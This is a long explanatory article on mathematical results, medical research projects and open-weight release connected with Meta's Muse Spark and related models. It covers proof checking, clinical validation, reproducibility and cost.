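*ax*² + 2*bxy* + *cy*² = 1

Each point gives one equation for the unknowns *a*, *b* and *c*, so three points usually determine them. The points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give *a* = *c* = 1 and *b* = −½, which is an ellipse. If the last point is (¼, ¼) instead, *b* = 7 and the curve is a hyperbola. No centred ellipse passes through these three points, because any that passes through (1, 0) and (0, 1) has (¼, ¼) in its interior.

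In *d* dimensions, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, and a symmetric matrix *S* replaces the three unknowns in the equation, which is now xᵀ*S*x = 1. *S* has *d*(*d* + 1)/2 independent entries, or 5,050 for *d* = 100, so the equations alone generally have a solution for up to 5,050 points. The solution is an ellipsoid only if all the eigenvalues of *S* are positive, which is a much stricter requirement. According to a 2012 conjecture, the limit for random points with Gaussian coordinates is about *d*²/4, or 2,500 points in 100 dimensions.

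The number *d*²/4 comes from a simplified version of the problem. Each point x enters the equations through the matrix xxᵀ. The simplified version replaces the random part of each matrix with a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise that has matching averages and covariances. The equations then define a random flat slice of the space of symmetric matrices, and the question is whether this slice meets the cone of matrices without negative eigenvalues. By a standard geometric measure, the cone has exactly half the dimension of the whole space. A random slice therefore usually meets the cone if there are fewer than about *d*(*d* + 1)/4 equations, which is close to *d*²/4 when *d* is large.

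This is not yet a proof, because the real matrices each depend on only *d* numbers and so are far from noise. Earlier work had made the comparison rigorous for ellipsoids that pass near the points, but a solution must pass exactly through them.

A full proof has to show that no ellipsoid exists above the limit and that one does exist below it. One way to show that none exists is to multiply the equations by numbers that add up to zero and then add the equations together. For the three points that failed, the multipliers 1, 1 and −2 work. The right-hand side becomes 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, while the left-hand side becomes ⅞*a* − ¼*b* + ⅞*c*, which is positive for every ellipse, so no ellipse satisfies all three equations. One way to show that an ellipsoid exists below the limit is to start with an approximate one and correct it.

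Arslan's paper proves both halves but does not settle what happens exactly at the threshold. According to Meta, Muse Spark helped develop and revise the proof strategies under Arslan's guidance, and four other mathematicians on the team checked and refined the arguments.

Three other groups had posted their own solutions in August. *The sharp SAT/UNSAT phase transition in random ellipsoid fitting* (Misiakiewicz and Wen, 2026) also shows that below the threshold there is an ellipsoid that isn't extremely stretched or flattened. *Sharp Phase Transition for Ellipsoid Fitting* (De la Cerda, Potechin and colleagues, 2026) uses a step-by-step construction and establishes the threshold up to a factor that approaches 1 as *d* grows. *Universality and sharp thresholds for ellipsoid fitting* (Koehler and Sohn, 2026) covers more kinds of random points, for which the threshold can differ from *d*²/4.

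Meta wrote that it learned of this work only after finishing its own, and that the approaches differ. With four separate proofs, the theorem is very likely true, and mathematicians would have had the answer in August without Muse Spark.

### A wave that must collapse

Leonard Dinh's paper is about a model of a wave inspired by laser physics. The equation is

*i* ∂*u*/∂*t* = Δ²*u* − |*u*|^(8/*N*) *u*

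where *u* is the wave and *N* is the number of dimensions. The first term on the right spreads the wave out, and the second pulls it together where it is already strong. Two quantities stay constant over time: the mass, ∫|*u*|², and the energy,

*E* = ½ ∫|Δ*u*|² − *N*/(2*N* + 8) ∫|*u*|^(2 + 8/*N*)

If the energy is negative, the focusing part is larger than the spreading part. Squeezing the wave to half its width without changing its mass multiplies both parts by 16, so the focusing part stays larger. But this alone doesn't show that the wave collapses to a point in a finite time, because it could instead keep getting narrower forever.

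A classic argument shows that solutions of the ordinary Schrödinger equation, which has Δ instead of Δ², can break down. Let *V* measure how far the wave extends from its centre. At the corresponding power of *u*, *V*″ equals a positive constant times *E*. When *E* is negative, *V* curves downward like the path of a thrown ball and would fall below zero by a certain time. Since *V* can't be negative, the solution must break down before then.

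The equation with Δ² has no such identity, so Boulenger and Lenzmann (2015), in *Blowup for Biharmonic NLS*, had to leave both possibilities open for waves that are symmetric around a centre. A proof of collapse has to rule out slower growth that stays finite at every moment. A simple example of such growth is *z*′ = *z*, where *z* grows exponentially. If instead *z*′ = *z*² and *z* starts at 1, then *z* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1.

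Dinh proved that in two or more dimensions, a symmetric wave with negative energy always collapses in finite time, as computer simulations had suggested in 2002. He chose the problem and supplied the key ideas. Muse Spark helped with calculations, tested possible arguments and revised the text of the proof. Two other mathematicians reviewed and refined the work.

Nguyen and Dinh (2026), specialists outside the project, wrote in *Nonradial Finite-Time Blow-up for the Mass-Critical Inhomogeneous Biharmonic NLS* that the result resolves the symmetric case left open in 2015. (This Dinh is Van Duong Dinh, a different person.) Their citation is encouraging because they work on closely related equations, but they don't report having checked the proof.

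Their own theorem covers waves without symmetry, in an equation whose focusing term carries an extra factor |*x*|^(−*b*). This factor weakens the focusing away from the centre, and their estimates contain the exponent 1 − *b*/4. As long as this exponent is less than 1, they can control the error terms and obtain the faster kind of growth. Setting *b* = 0 gives Leonard Dinh's equation, but the exponent is then 1 and the argument fails. Neither paper settles the original equation for waves without symmetry.

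### A counterexample in group theory

Joseph Phillip Brennan and Milana Golich worked with Muse Spark to disprove M. Kida's 2024 conjecture that every "semiabelian" finite group is also "monomial". Mathematicians use finite groups to describe symmetry.

A group is abelian if the order in which its elements are combined makes no difference. Semiabelian groups, which Kisilevsky, Neftin and Sonn (2009) define in *On the minimal ramification problem for semiabelian groups*, are those that can be built from abelian groups by certain standard operations. *Conjectures of Brumer, Gross and Stark* (2017) defines a monomial group as one in which each irreducible character comes from a linear character of a subgroup. This means that every basic way of writing the group as matrices can be arranged so that each matrix has only one non-zero entry in each row and column.

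SL(2,3), a natural first candidate for a counterexample, fails because it isn't semiabelian. It has 24 elements and is the smallest group that isn't monomial. One of its basic descriptions uses 2 × 2 matrices, which could have the required form only if the group had a subgroup of 12 elements, and it has none. SL(2,3) isn't semiabelian for the same reason. A semiabelian group is the product of a smaller semiabelian subgroup and an abelian normal subgroup. The largest abelian normal subgroup of SL(2,3) has two elements, so the other subgroup would need 12.

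Brennan and Golich therefore needed a group that has one property without the other. One such group is enough to disprove the conjecture, and a reader can check it without knowing how they or the model found it. Andres Barei and John Portin reviewed their paper.

### Checking a proof

A much more famous counterexample, to the Jacobian conjecture, shows how much a reader can check without trusting the discoverer. In its three-variable case, the conjecture concerns maps that turn three numbers into three others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant is calculated from the map's derivatives. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a map of the same kind must reverse the first one.

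In July 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a formula that disproves it and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported. With *w* = 1 + *xy*, the three outputs are

*w*³*z* + *y*²*w*(1 + 3*w*)

*y* + 3*xw*²*z* + 3*xy*²(1 + 3*w*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map sends the points (0, 2, −16), (1, −1, 5) and (−1, 2, 8) to the same output, (0, 2, 0), which anyone can check by hand. It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (0, 2, 0) back to all three points. The remaining step is to show that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes about a page of algebra.

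This counterexample is valid whatever mathematics papers Claude Fable saw in training, whereas a benchmark score can mislead if the model saw the answers.

Most proofs are harder to check. The ellipsoid and wave papers rely on long chains of estimates, and one wrong inequality could break the argument. Experts usually check such proofs by reading every step, which can take weeks, and they do miss errors. Text from a language model makes this harder because it can sound equally confident whether a step is right or wrong. Meta named the reviewers of its papers, which journals don't usually do, but the four who checked Arslan's proof were on his team. Referees with no connection to the project would be a stronger check.

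The alternative is a proof assistant such as Lean. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explained in an article about OpenAI's proofs, this check removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

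A mismatch could happen in the ellipsoid problem if someone left out the condition that the eigenvalues of *S* must be positive. The statement would then allow hyperbolas and similar shapes, and Lean could accept a valid proof that the limit is about *d*²/2, twice the right answer.

### What the papers leave out

Six correct proofs don't establish the model's success rate, and other companies' announcements also leave it out. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), OpenAI presented ten results from an unreleased model and said each cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out in a blog post that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

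Dinh supplied the key ideas, so his paper is evidence that Muse Spark can help a specialist, but not that it could have solved the problem alone. Someone could test whether it could by giving the model only the problem statement many times and counting the correct proofs.

An open problem may be easy or unimportant. In *Idempotent-free non-solvable evolution algebras over ℂ*, Hu and Wen (2026) disproved a recent conjecture about evolution algebras, which mathematicians first studied in connection with genetics. Their counterexample has only three dimensions, and the proof takes less than a page. An equivalent algebra had already appeared in a classification published in 2017, but the conjecture was so new that nobody had looked there. Kida's conjecture was two years old when Meta presented the disproof, so its age is little evidence of how hard it was. The question about waves had been open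 for 11 years and had attracted specialists, so answering it is probably a greater achievement.

A problem may also be listed as open only because someone missed the solution. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the problem list, didn't know about, so its contribution was a useful literature search rather than new mathematics.

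### FAIR's earlier work

FAIR worked on mathematics long before Muse Spark. In 2022, it built HyperTree Proof Search, which searched for proofs in formal languages, including Lean. A neural network suggested next steps, the proof assistant rejected the invalid ones, and the system explored the most promising branches. In 2024, FAIR researchers and colleagues trained a model to find Lyapunov functions, which show that a changing system will stay stable. For example, if *x*′ = −*x* + *y* and *y*′ = −*x* − *y*, the function *V* = *x*² + *y*² satisfies *V*′ = −2*V*, so *V* shrinks towards zero and the system settles down. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking it takes only a derivative and a test of its sign. The model found functions for particular systems, not a method that works for all of them, so Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* overstated the result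 when it described Meta as cracking a problem that had stymied mathematicians for a century.

### Comparison with models that are not public

The six papers are modest by the standards of late 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had already covered long-standing problems, and the company published Lean versions of the proofs. By October 7, it had released a much larger collection from another internal model. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a selection of 188 papers, on topics from the speed of matrix multiplication to the number of colours needed for the plane. Only some have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues".

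Soon afterwards, models that the public can't use solved even more famous problems. In November, AI produced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. In December, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

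None of Meta's six results is comparable in importance. But they came from a different kind of collaboration, in which mathematicians chose the problems and used an ordinary chatbot. This makes them weaker evidence of what AI can do by itself, but better evidence of what a mathematician can do with a widely available tool. OpenAI offers such tools too, and in August it described a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models.

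Muse Spark began as a closed model, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Muse Spark Open, the only version Meta has released for download, came out after the six papers. Meta didn't say in the announcement which hosted version it was based on, although the file name of the announcement's picture contains "muse-spark-1-2". Meta also gave the open version extra safety training. A mathematician who downloads it to repeat Dinh's or Arslan's conversations can't assume it is the same model they used.

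## Early-stage projects in hospitals and medical schools

Between July and November 2026, Meta described seven medical projects that involve its models, including the Columbia work on rare diseases. It didn't report that any of them had improved patients' health. Unlike a proof, which readers can check as soon as it appears, a medical tool takes years to evaluate because doctors have to use it and then see how their patients do.

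### Finding where seizures start

During a seizure, large groups of brain cells fire together uncontrollably. In many patients, seizures start in one region, the **epileptogenic zone**, and spread from there. Drugs don't control seizures in about a third of people with epilepsy, and surgery to remove the zone is often their best chance of a cure. This surgery fails in roughly half of cases, mainly because the zone is hard to identify, according to *Thirty New Personalised ‘Virtual Brain Twins’ Offer Ground Truth for Epilepsy Research* from EBRAINS, a European platform for brain data and simulation.

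Pierre Bourdillon's project at the Rothschild Foundation Hospital in Paris is about this problem. Many epilepsy patients' MRI scans look normal, and a visible scar isn't always the source of the seizures. But a scan sometimes does show a scar or malformation that causes them, so Meta's statement that epilepsy "can't be directly visualized in brain images" is slightly too strong.

Doctors can also insert thin electrodes deep into the brain and wait for a seizure, a method known as stereo-electroencephalography (SEEG). The electrodes record accurately but only from the tissue around them. Suppose a seizure starts in region A, which has no electrode, and spreads to region B after 0.2 seconds and region C after 0.5 seconds. Electrodes in B and C would record activity in B first, so B would look like the source. Each electrode carries a small risk of bleeding, so surgeons can't put them everywhere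 and need a good idea of where to look before they start.

Bourdillon is developing a tool to simulate seizures that start in different regions. A doctor would choose the simulation that best matches the patient, and its starting point would become the hypothesis about where the patient's seizures begin. Meta's release doesn't explain how the tool will generate the seizures, but other researchers already simulate them with equations. In simplified form, the activity *x* of region *i* changes according to

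d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *f*(*xᵢ*, *eᵢ*) + *K* Σ*ⱼ* *Cᵢⱼ*(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*)

The function *f* describes how the region behaves by itself, and *eᵢ* is its excitability. *Cᵢⱼ* is the strength of its connection to region *j*, which researchers estimate from an MRI scan, and *K* sets how much connections matter overall. To simulate a seizure from A, the researcher gives A a high excitability and runs the equations. The seizure spreads first to regions strongly connected to A. The researcher then repeats this for B, C and every other candidate.

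In the example, the recording shows a delay of 0.30 seconds between B and C. A simulated seizure starting in A might give a delay of 0.31 seconds, and one starting in B might give 0.80. The match correctly points to A even though A has no electrode, which is the method's main attraction. But a seizure starting in a fourth region, D, might give 0.28 seconds. The difference between A and D is too small to trust, because the connection strengths are only estimates and the patient's next seizure may spread slightly differently. More electrodes or a longer stretch of the recording could separate the two. The tool should report both regions, not only the best match.

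A ready-made library of seizures simulated in an average brain would be quick to use, but patients' brain connections differ, especially after a stroke or an earlier operation. Building a separate model for each patient avoids this problem but takes more data and work.

Meta says the project uses NeuralSet, Brain2Qwerty v2, TRIBE v2 and DINOv3, but not which step each one is for. NeuralSet has an obvious use in lining up the hospital's scans and recordings from different machines. The role of the two brain models is harder to guess. Researchers have tested Brain2Qwerty v2 on typing and TRIBE v2 on responses to films and sounds, and there is no particular reason to expect a model of ordinary brain activity to predict how a seizure spreads. Bourdillon's team may be adapting parts of them to the hospital's own recordings.

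To test such a tool, researchers need cases in which they know the true source, and real patients rarely provide them. If the seizures stop after surgery, the zone was probably in the tissue the surgeon removed, but it may have been only a small part of it. EBRAINS therefore offers an open dataset of 30 virtual patients whose zones are known because researchers chose them. These help catch bad methods early, but a tool that uses the same equations as the virtual patients has an unfair advantage, because a real brain doesn't follow those equations exactly.

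### What a wrong match would cost

If a surgeon removes the wrong region, the patient loses healthy tissue and continues to have seizures. Seizures may return if the surgeon removes too little of the right region, while removing too much can damage memory, speech or movement, depending on the location. EBRAINS's *How The Virtual Brain can help patients with epilepsy* also notes that surgery can cause new problems because part of the brain is gone.

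A wrong match would do less damage if doctors used it only to decide where to place electrodes, because the recordings could show that the hypothesis was wrong before anyone removed tissue. The patient would still have gone through an invasive test for little benefit. But if doctors relied on the simulation and put all their electrodes near one region, the seizure would still reach some of them eventually, and the recording could seem to confirm the mistake.

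Meta also mentioned implanted devices that disrupt seizures, and said the simulations could help restore speech and movement after brain injuries. Doctors can switch off or reprogram a badly placed device, so a wrong match is easier to correct than after surgery. Restoring speech and movement is a more distant goal, because knowing where a seizure starts doesn't show how to replace a lost ability.

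### COPES, a coach for medical procedures

Medical students often practise a procedure a few times on a mannequin and then perform it on a patient under supervision. Peter DeBlieux's team at Louisiana State University (LSU) is developing COPES, an experimental virtual reality system, to give them more practice. It uses Meta's Quest 3 headset and several Meta models, including Muse Glimmer, SAM 3 and DINOv3. The team wants it to assess students as they work and give advice on their technique, clinical reasoning and communication with patients.

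Meta hasn't said what each model does. Muse Glimmer is a language model, so it is the natural choice for talking to the student. SAM 3 would be of little use in a purely virtual room, where the software already has the position of every object, but it could outline real hands, instruments or a mannequin in images from the headset's cameras. DINOv3 could then help compare the student's actions with recordings of experts. Good advice on technique will depend on getting this visual step right. If SAM 3 labels the student's thumb as part of a syringe, Muse Glimmer may tell the student, with no sign of doubt, to correct an error that the student didn't make.

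LSU has built medical simulations before, including one with its emergency medicine department for a two-handed, ultrasound-guided injection in the neck, described in *VR Midline Procedure Surgical Training*. Such simulations let students repeat a difficult task safely. COPES is more ambitious because it would also have to assess how well they did it.

More than 100 students at the University of Illinois tried a similar system, SpatialTutor, which displays guidance for inserting a needle and answers questions during practice. Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *New AI and mixed reality-powered healthcare simulation platform strengthens medical training* reports that the students found it easy to use and became more confident. Greater confidence is good only if skill also improves, since a student who is confident but wrong may be slower to ask for help.

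A study published in *JAMA Surgery* in August 2025 directly measured the skills of 87 medical students in a virtual-reality simulation of brain surgery. The students received feedback from AI alone, instruction from an expert, or coaching from an expert who could see the AI's analysis. According to Particle.news' *AI-Augmented Coaching Enhances Skill and Safety in Neurosurgical Training*, the last group learned faster than the other two and was better at controlling bleeding and sparing tissue.

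This is encouraging for AI in medical training, but less so for one of the main reasons to build COPES. Meta says virtual instruction could bring good training to people anywhere, including places with few resources. Those places are short of expert teachers, and the best results in the study came from having one. COPES could still be worthwhile there if it is better than the training students get now, which may be very little. To find out, LSU could randomly assign students to COPES or their usual training, then test them on a real mannequin. The examiners scoring them wouldn't know which training each student had received.

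### A robotic wheelchair in Pittsburgh

The most tangible project is the University of Pittsburgh's Robotic Assistive Mobility and Manipulation Platform (RAMMP), a wheelchair with a robotic arm. The federal health research agency ARPA-H is providing up to $41.5 million over five years. The university announced the award in November 2025, and the team showed a prototype in April 2026 after six months of work.

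D.J. Stemmler, a disability activist who uses a wheelchair and advised the project, demonstrated the arm. She controlled it with a touch pad, and it opened doors, fetched a coffee and brought the cup to her mouth. Pittwire's *The next generation of wheelchairs can navigate curbs and hold beverages* (2026) also describes how the chair climbs a high kerb. It lifts its front wheels onto the pavement, drives forward to bring up the large central wheels, then moves forward again until the back wheels are up.

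Before the arm can pick up a cup, the software has to find the cup in a camera image. Meta's *Reimagining Independence* (2026) explains how the team trained a program to do this. The team used SAM to outline objects in a large number of images, which saved people from labelling them by hand. They then fine-tuned RF-DETR, a small, fast object detector that builds on DINOv2, on these images. On the first prototype, tools based on DINO look for cups, kerbs and the buttons of automatic doors.

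The system described in Meta's post uses DINOv2 for the chair's vision and SAM to prepare the training data. The post also promotes the newer DINOv3 and has a heading about running DINOv3 and SAM on small, battery-powered devices, but it lists DINOv3 and SAM 3.1 as models the team plans to add. The team is also still working on voice commands and on letting users select an object by touch.

Labelling images with SAM saves a lot of time, but the detector can learn SAM's mistakes. If SAM often misses glass cups, the detector will probably miss them too, and a test on images that SAM labelled won't reveal the problem. The team needs a separate set of test images that people have labelled.

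The demonstration shows that the chair and arm can do these tasks, at least with an experienced user. It doesn't show how often they fail, and Meta gave no figures for this. Even if the arm picks the right object 99 per cent of the time, someone who uses it 50 times a day will encounter a mistake every two days on average. Grasping the wrong cup is only a nuisance, but failing to detect a kerb could tip the chair over. The team will therefore need separate error rates for different objects, measured in rain and poor light as well as in a bright hall.

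### The five-university grants

The $2 million that Meta announced in October 2026 goes to Louisiana State University, UTHealth Houston, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), Indiana University and Ohio State's medical college. That is an average of $400,000 each, less than a twentieth of what RAMMP could receive in a typical year. The money has to cover physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and mathematics as well as medicine. In its announcement, Meta described one project each at Louisiana State, Indiana and Ohio State, but none at Caltech or UTHealth Houston.

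The Louisiana project, Eyes-On, is for babies who breathe through a tracheostomy tube, which enters the windpipe through the neck. If the tube comes out, the baby can suffocate, and it can't cry for help because the air no longer passes through its vocal cords. Michael Dunham's team wants to use a bedside camera to detect a displaced tube or signs of distress. It has published a proof of concept and is exploring whether SAM can track the tube.

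False alarms could be the hardest part. A camera that checks the tube once a second makes 86,400 checks a day, so even if only one check in 10,000 wrongly triggers an alarm, nurses will respond to about nine false alarms a day for each baby. After a week, they may respond more slowly. The software could wait for ten bad checks in a row before sounding the alarm, which would filter out most brief errors but delay help in a real emergency by ten seconds. Waiting would not solve the problem of a blanket over the tube.

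At Indiana University, David Crandall is studying conversations that involve older people with dementia. Someone with dementia may lose track of a sentence or use the wrong word, and ordinary chatbots handle this badly. Crandall wants chatbots and social robots to adapt to the individual, and Meta presents the project as research into whether they can. A smooth conversation won't be enough to show that they have adapted, because a chatbot that agrees with everything can sound pleasant without understanding the person.

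Yuan Xue leads the Ohio State project with the cardiologist Yuchi Han and the AI researcher Xia Ning. They want to predict who will develop heart failure with preserved ejection fraction (HFpEF), which accounts for about half of all heart failure. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat:

ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume after the beat) / volume when full

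In heart failure with preserved ejection fraction (HFpEF), the heart pumps out a normal share of the blood it holds with each beat, but it is often too stiff to fill properly, so the patient still gets breathless. For example, a chamber that holds 120 millilitres when full and 50 after a beat has a normal ejection fraction of 58 per cent. Obesity causes similar symptoms, and doctors often don't begin a formal evaluation until they already suspect heart failure. About 3 million people in the United States have HFpEF, according to Molinek (2026). That article, *Debilitating and rising form of heart failure is target of new multi-modal*, describes a separate study that uses imaging, invasive heart tests and tissue samples.

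The Ohio State team wants to use data that hospitals already have: abdominal CT scans, medical records and, where available, electrocardiograms (ECGs). This would be much cheaper than testing everyone. But suppose 200 of 10,000 patients with a CT scan will develop HFpEF, and the model finds 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the others. It will flag 160 people correctly and 980 incorrectly, so only 14 per cent of those it flags will get the disease. That may be acceptable if the next step is a cheap blood test, but not if it is an invasive procedure.

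The team is designing the model to work when some data are missing. This is necessary, but it could let the model learn from which tests a patient had, as well as from the results. Doctors order ECGs mostly for patients they already suspect of having heart problems, so the model could learn that simply having an ECG on file means higher risk. It would then score well on old records while mainly reproducing the doctors' suspicions. The researchers could check for this by giving a simple model only the list of tests each patient had, without the results, and measuring how well it predicts the disease.

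LSU describes a broader programme than Meta does. Its announcement, which Targeted News Service republished, covers five projects on four campuses. Besides virtual-reality training and the protection of babies, the projects aim to tell patients what to expect after surgery, alert staff to falls and improve cancer care.

### From prototype to patients

A tool like Bourdillon's would normally go through several kinds of tests before doctors rely on it, starting with data from past patients. For people who had surgery years ago, the hospital could give the tool only the information available beforehand and compare its choice with the tissue the surgeon removed. A good tool's choice should fall inside that tissue if the surgery worked, and often outside it if the surgery failed. If the test left out the failed surgeries, a tool that simply copied the surgeons would get a perfect score.

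The next step is to test the tools in other hospitals, which have different scanners, electrodes and patients. A tool can work well in Paris and badly in a hospital that treats more children or has an older MRI machine. This is also a question of fairness. *A call for ethical, equitable, and effective artificial intelligence to improve care* (Josephson, Beniczky and colleagues, 2026) sets out a roadmap for the International League Against Epilepsy on AI that benefits all people with epilepsy.

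The tool can then run on new patients without affecting their care, often called shadow mode by developers. Doctors make their decisions as usual, and researchers later compare them with the tool's output. This exposes practical problems, such as late scans, that may not show up in a tidy set of old records. Atman Health, a company developing a different AI system for heart failure, plans a single-centre study of this kind. Hodson (2026), in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*, reported that the company also plans to consult the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the first year and apply in month 12 for an exemption that allows tests of an unapproved device on patients. It hopes to file for marketing permission within 24 months through the De Novo route, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device.

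These are a company's targets, so delays are likely. RAMMP and Eyes-On may face similar requirements if their developers want to sell them in the United States, while Bourdillon's tool would need to meet European rules. COPES probably needs no such clearance because it trains staff and doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. If the Pittsburgh team replaces DINOv2 with DINOv3, it will also have to repeat its safety tests, because the chair may detect objects better on average but miss some that it used to find.

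Shadow mode can't show whether patients do better when doctors follow the tool's advice. That takes a controlled trial, such as EPINOV in epilepsy surgery. EPINOV is testing the Virtual Epileptic Patient, which uses equations like the one above and runs on The Virtual Brain, an open source simulator. The researchers fit the simulation to each patient's MRI, EEG and SEEG data, then use it to estimate the epileptogenic zone and simulate different operations. According to Freethink, the trial has enrolled 365 patients at 11 French hospitals since 2019 to find out whether the simulations improve the results of surgery.

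Even a trial of this size can miss a useful improvement. If surgery succeeds for a share *p*₁ of patients with usual care and *p*₂ with the simulation, the number of patients needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of evidence. Raising the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent would spare one patient in ten a failed operation, but a trial would need about 384 patients per group to detect that improvement. With 365 patients in two equal groups, the success rate would have to rise to about 64 or 65 per cent. It might have to rise further, because some patients in such a trial turn out to be unsuitable for surgery.

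EBRAINS described the trial's preliminary results as promising and expected the trial to last four years. Much of that time is unavoidable because doctors have to wait a year or more after each operation to see whether the seizures come back.

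## Does open release help science?

A hospital could build many of these tools on a closed model, which runs on its developer's servers and is available through a website or programming interface (API). Supporters of open release say downloadable weights are better for science because sensitive data can stay where they are, researchers can adapt the model, others can repeat the results, and costs fall.

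### Keeping data in the building

Keeping patient data in the hospital is the easiest advantage to establish, and it already affects which models researchers choose. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of how easily language models accept false medical claims, used five open-weight models, partly because US privacy rules push clinics towards running models themselves.

Closed models can also be private enough. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* notes that cloud services can address privacy concerns, for example through a contract that stops the provider from keeping the data or training on it. The hospital then has to trust the provider, but that isn't always riskier than trusting its own IT department to run a local model.

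Some users of open-weight models give up the advantage of keeping their data in-house. Muse Spark Open is too large for most hospital computers, so Meta listed seven companies that run it for customers. A hospital that uses one of these companies sends its data out, just as it would with a closed model. Fine-tuning on patient records adds another risk, because the model can memorise parts of them and reveal them if the hospital later shares the fine-tuned model.

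### Adapting a model

Researchers adapt open models more often than closed ones. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined about half a million papers that cite foundation models and worked out which models the researchers had actually used. Since 2019, 78 per cent of the models used were open. Researchers customised open models in 40 per cent of cases and closed models in 18 per cent.

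Part of this gap is self-selection, since a laboratory that plans to fine-tune a model will look for one it can download. The 18 per cent also shows that some closed models allow fine-tuning. But the provider of a closed model decides which fine-tuning options to offer, while the SYNAPS-I team could attach a new module to DINOv3.

Microsoft, Open Philanthropy/Good Ventures and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for the study, and OpenAI gave research credits. Microsoft and OpenAI both sell access to closed models, so the finding that open models dominate hardly helps them. The paper also suggests that scientists lose out by using small models, which suits the two companies better. Papers that used a model ten times larger appeared in journals with an impact factor 0.9 higher on average and got 1.2 times as many citations. Trišović and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. Well-funded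 groups can afford larger models and also tend to publish in better-known journals, which could explain much of the pattern.

Adapted models are also widely used outside science. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Fine-tuned versions of other models accounted for 21 per cent of downloads, and versions given further general training for 16 per cent.

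PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced fine-tuning tools for Muse Spark Open on the day of the model's release, but few laboratories have the hardware to fine-tune a model with 816 billion parameters. Nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than 1 billion parameters, as do most versions of DINOv3.

### Repeating a result

The strongest evidence for open weights concerns reproducibility. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology and found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6 per cent of these relied on at least one version that its provider had marked for retirement, and 34.3 per cent on at least one that the provider had already shut down. For 1,348 papers, or about 7 per cent,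 every closed model they used had been shut down. Only 14 per cent of the mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so often nobody can tell which model produced the result.

A model can also change while keeping its name. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which two versions of the same OpenAI models, released three months apart, differed by up to 60 per cent in how well they recognised prime numbers. A chatbot may add hidden instructions, filters or a web search, and an outsider can't tell which of these caused a given answer.

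How much open release matters depends on the research. According to Michaelov and colleagues, a closed model is good enough when others can check the output directly, as with the proofs that mathematicians wrote with Muse Spark. It is a poor choice for research that measures how well a model performs, and researchers can't study its inner workings. One author works at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the authors.

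Having the same weights doesn't guarantee the same output. A laboratory that stores Muse Spark Open at half a byte per parameter may get different answers from one that uses two bytes, and different chips or software can also change the results. Researchers therefore need to record the whole set-up. They also need to keep their own copy of the weights, in case the developer removes or replaces the file.

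Dong and colleagues measured whether someone could run the original experiment again, which is a narrower question than whether its conclusion is true. If a paper claims that language models in general make a certain mistake, testing newer models is more informative than retesting an old one. But a hospital that has tested one version on its own patients needs to be able to keep using that exact version.

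### Cost

Open weights are free to download, but running them costs money. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise its radiology reports. A suitable computer costs $30,000 and lasts three years, and electricity and upkeep add $5,000 a year, for a total of $15,000 a year. If a closed model costs 2 cents per report, the hospital saves money with its own computer only above 750,000 reports a year. With a smaller model that needs $1,500 a year in equipment and electricity, the hospital would break even at 75,000 reports a year. Both thresholds would be higher if staff time were included.

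*A review for navigating the trade-offs* compares open and closed models for extracting information from medical texts and reaches a similar view. Open models are cheap to run once the equipment is in place, while pay-per-use access can become expensive at large volumes.

Surprisingly, richer countries tend to use open models in a larger share of their papers. Dong and colleagues found that a 10-percentage-point higher share of papers using open-weight language models was associated with a 20 to 33 per cent higher GDP per person, depending on the year. The association was weaker for closed models. These are only correlations, but the cost of equipment may explain them. Anyone with a credit card can use an API, while a large open model needs expensive chips, so free weights alone don't put poorer universities on an equal footing.

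The savings are clearer for specialised models. UMA runs on a single graphics chip, and a chemist who downloads it benefits from billions of core-hours of calculations that Meta paid for.

### How open models compare with closed ones

These advantages matter little if the open model gives worse answers. Most direct comparisons test language models in medicine.

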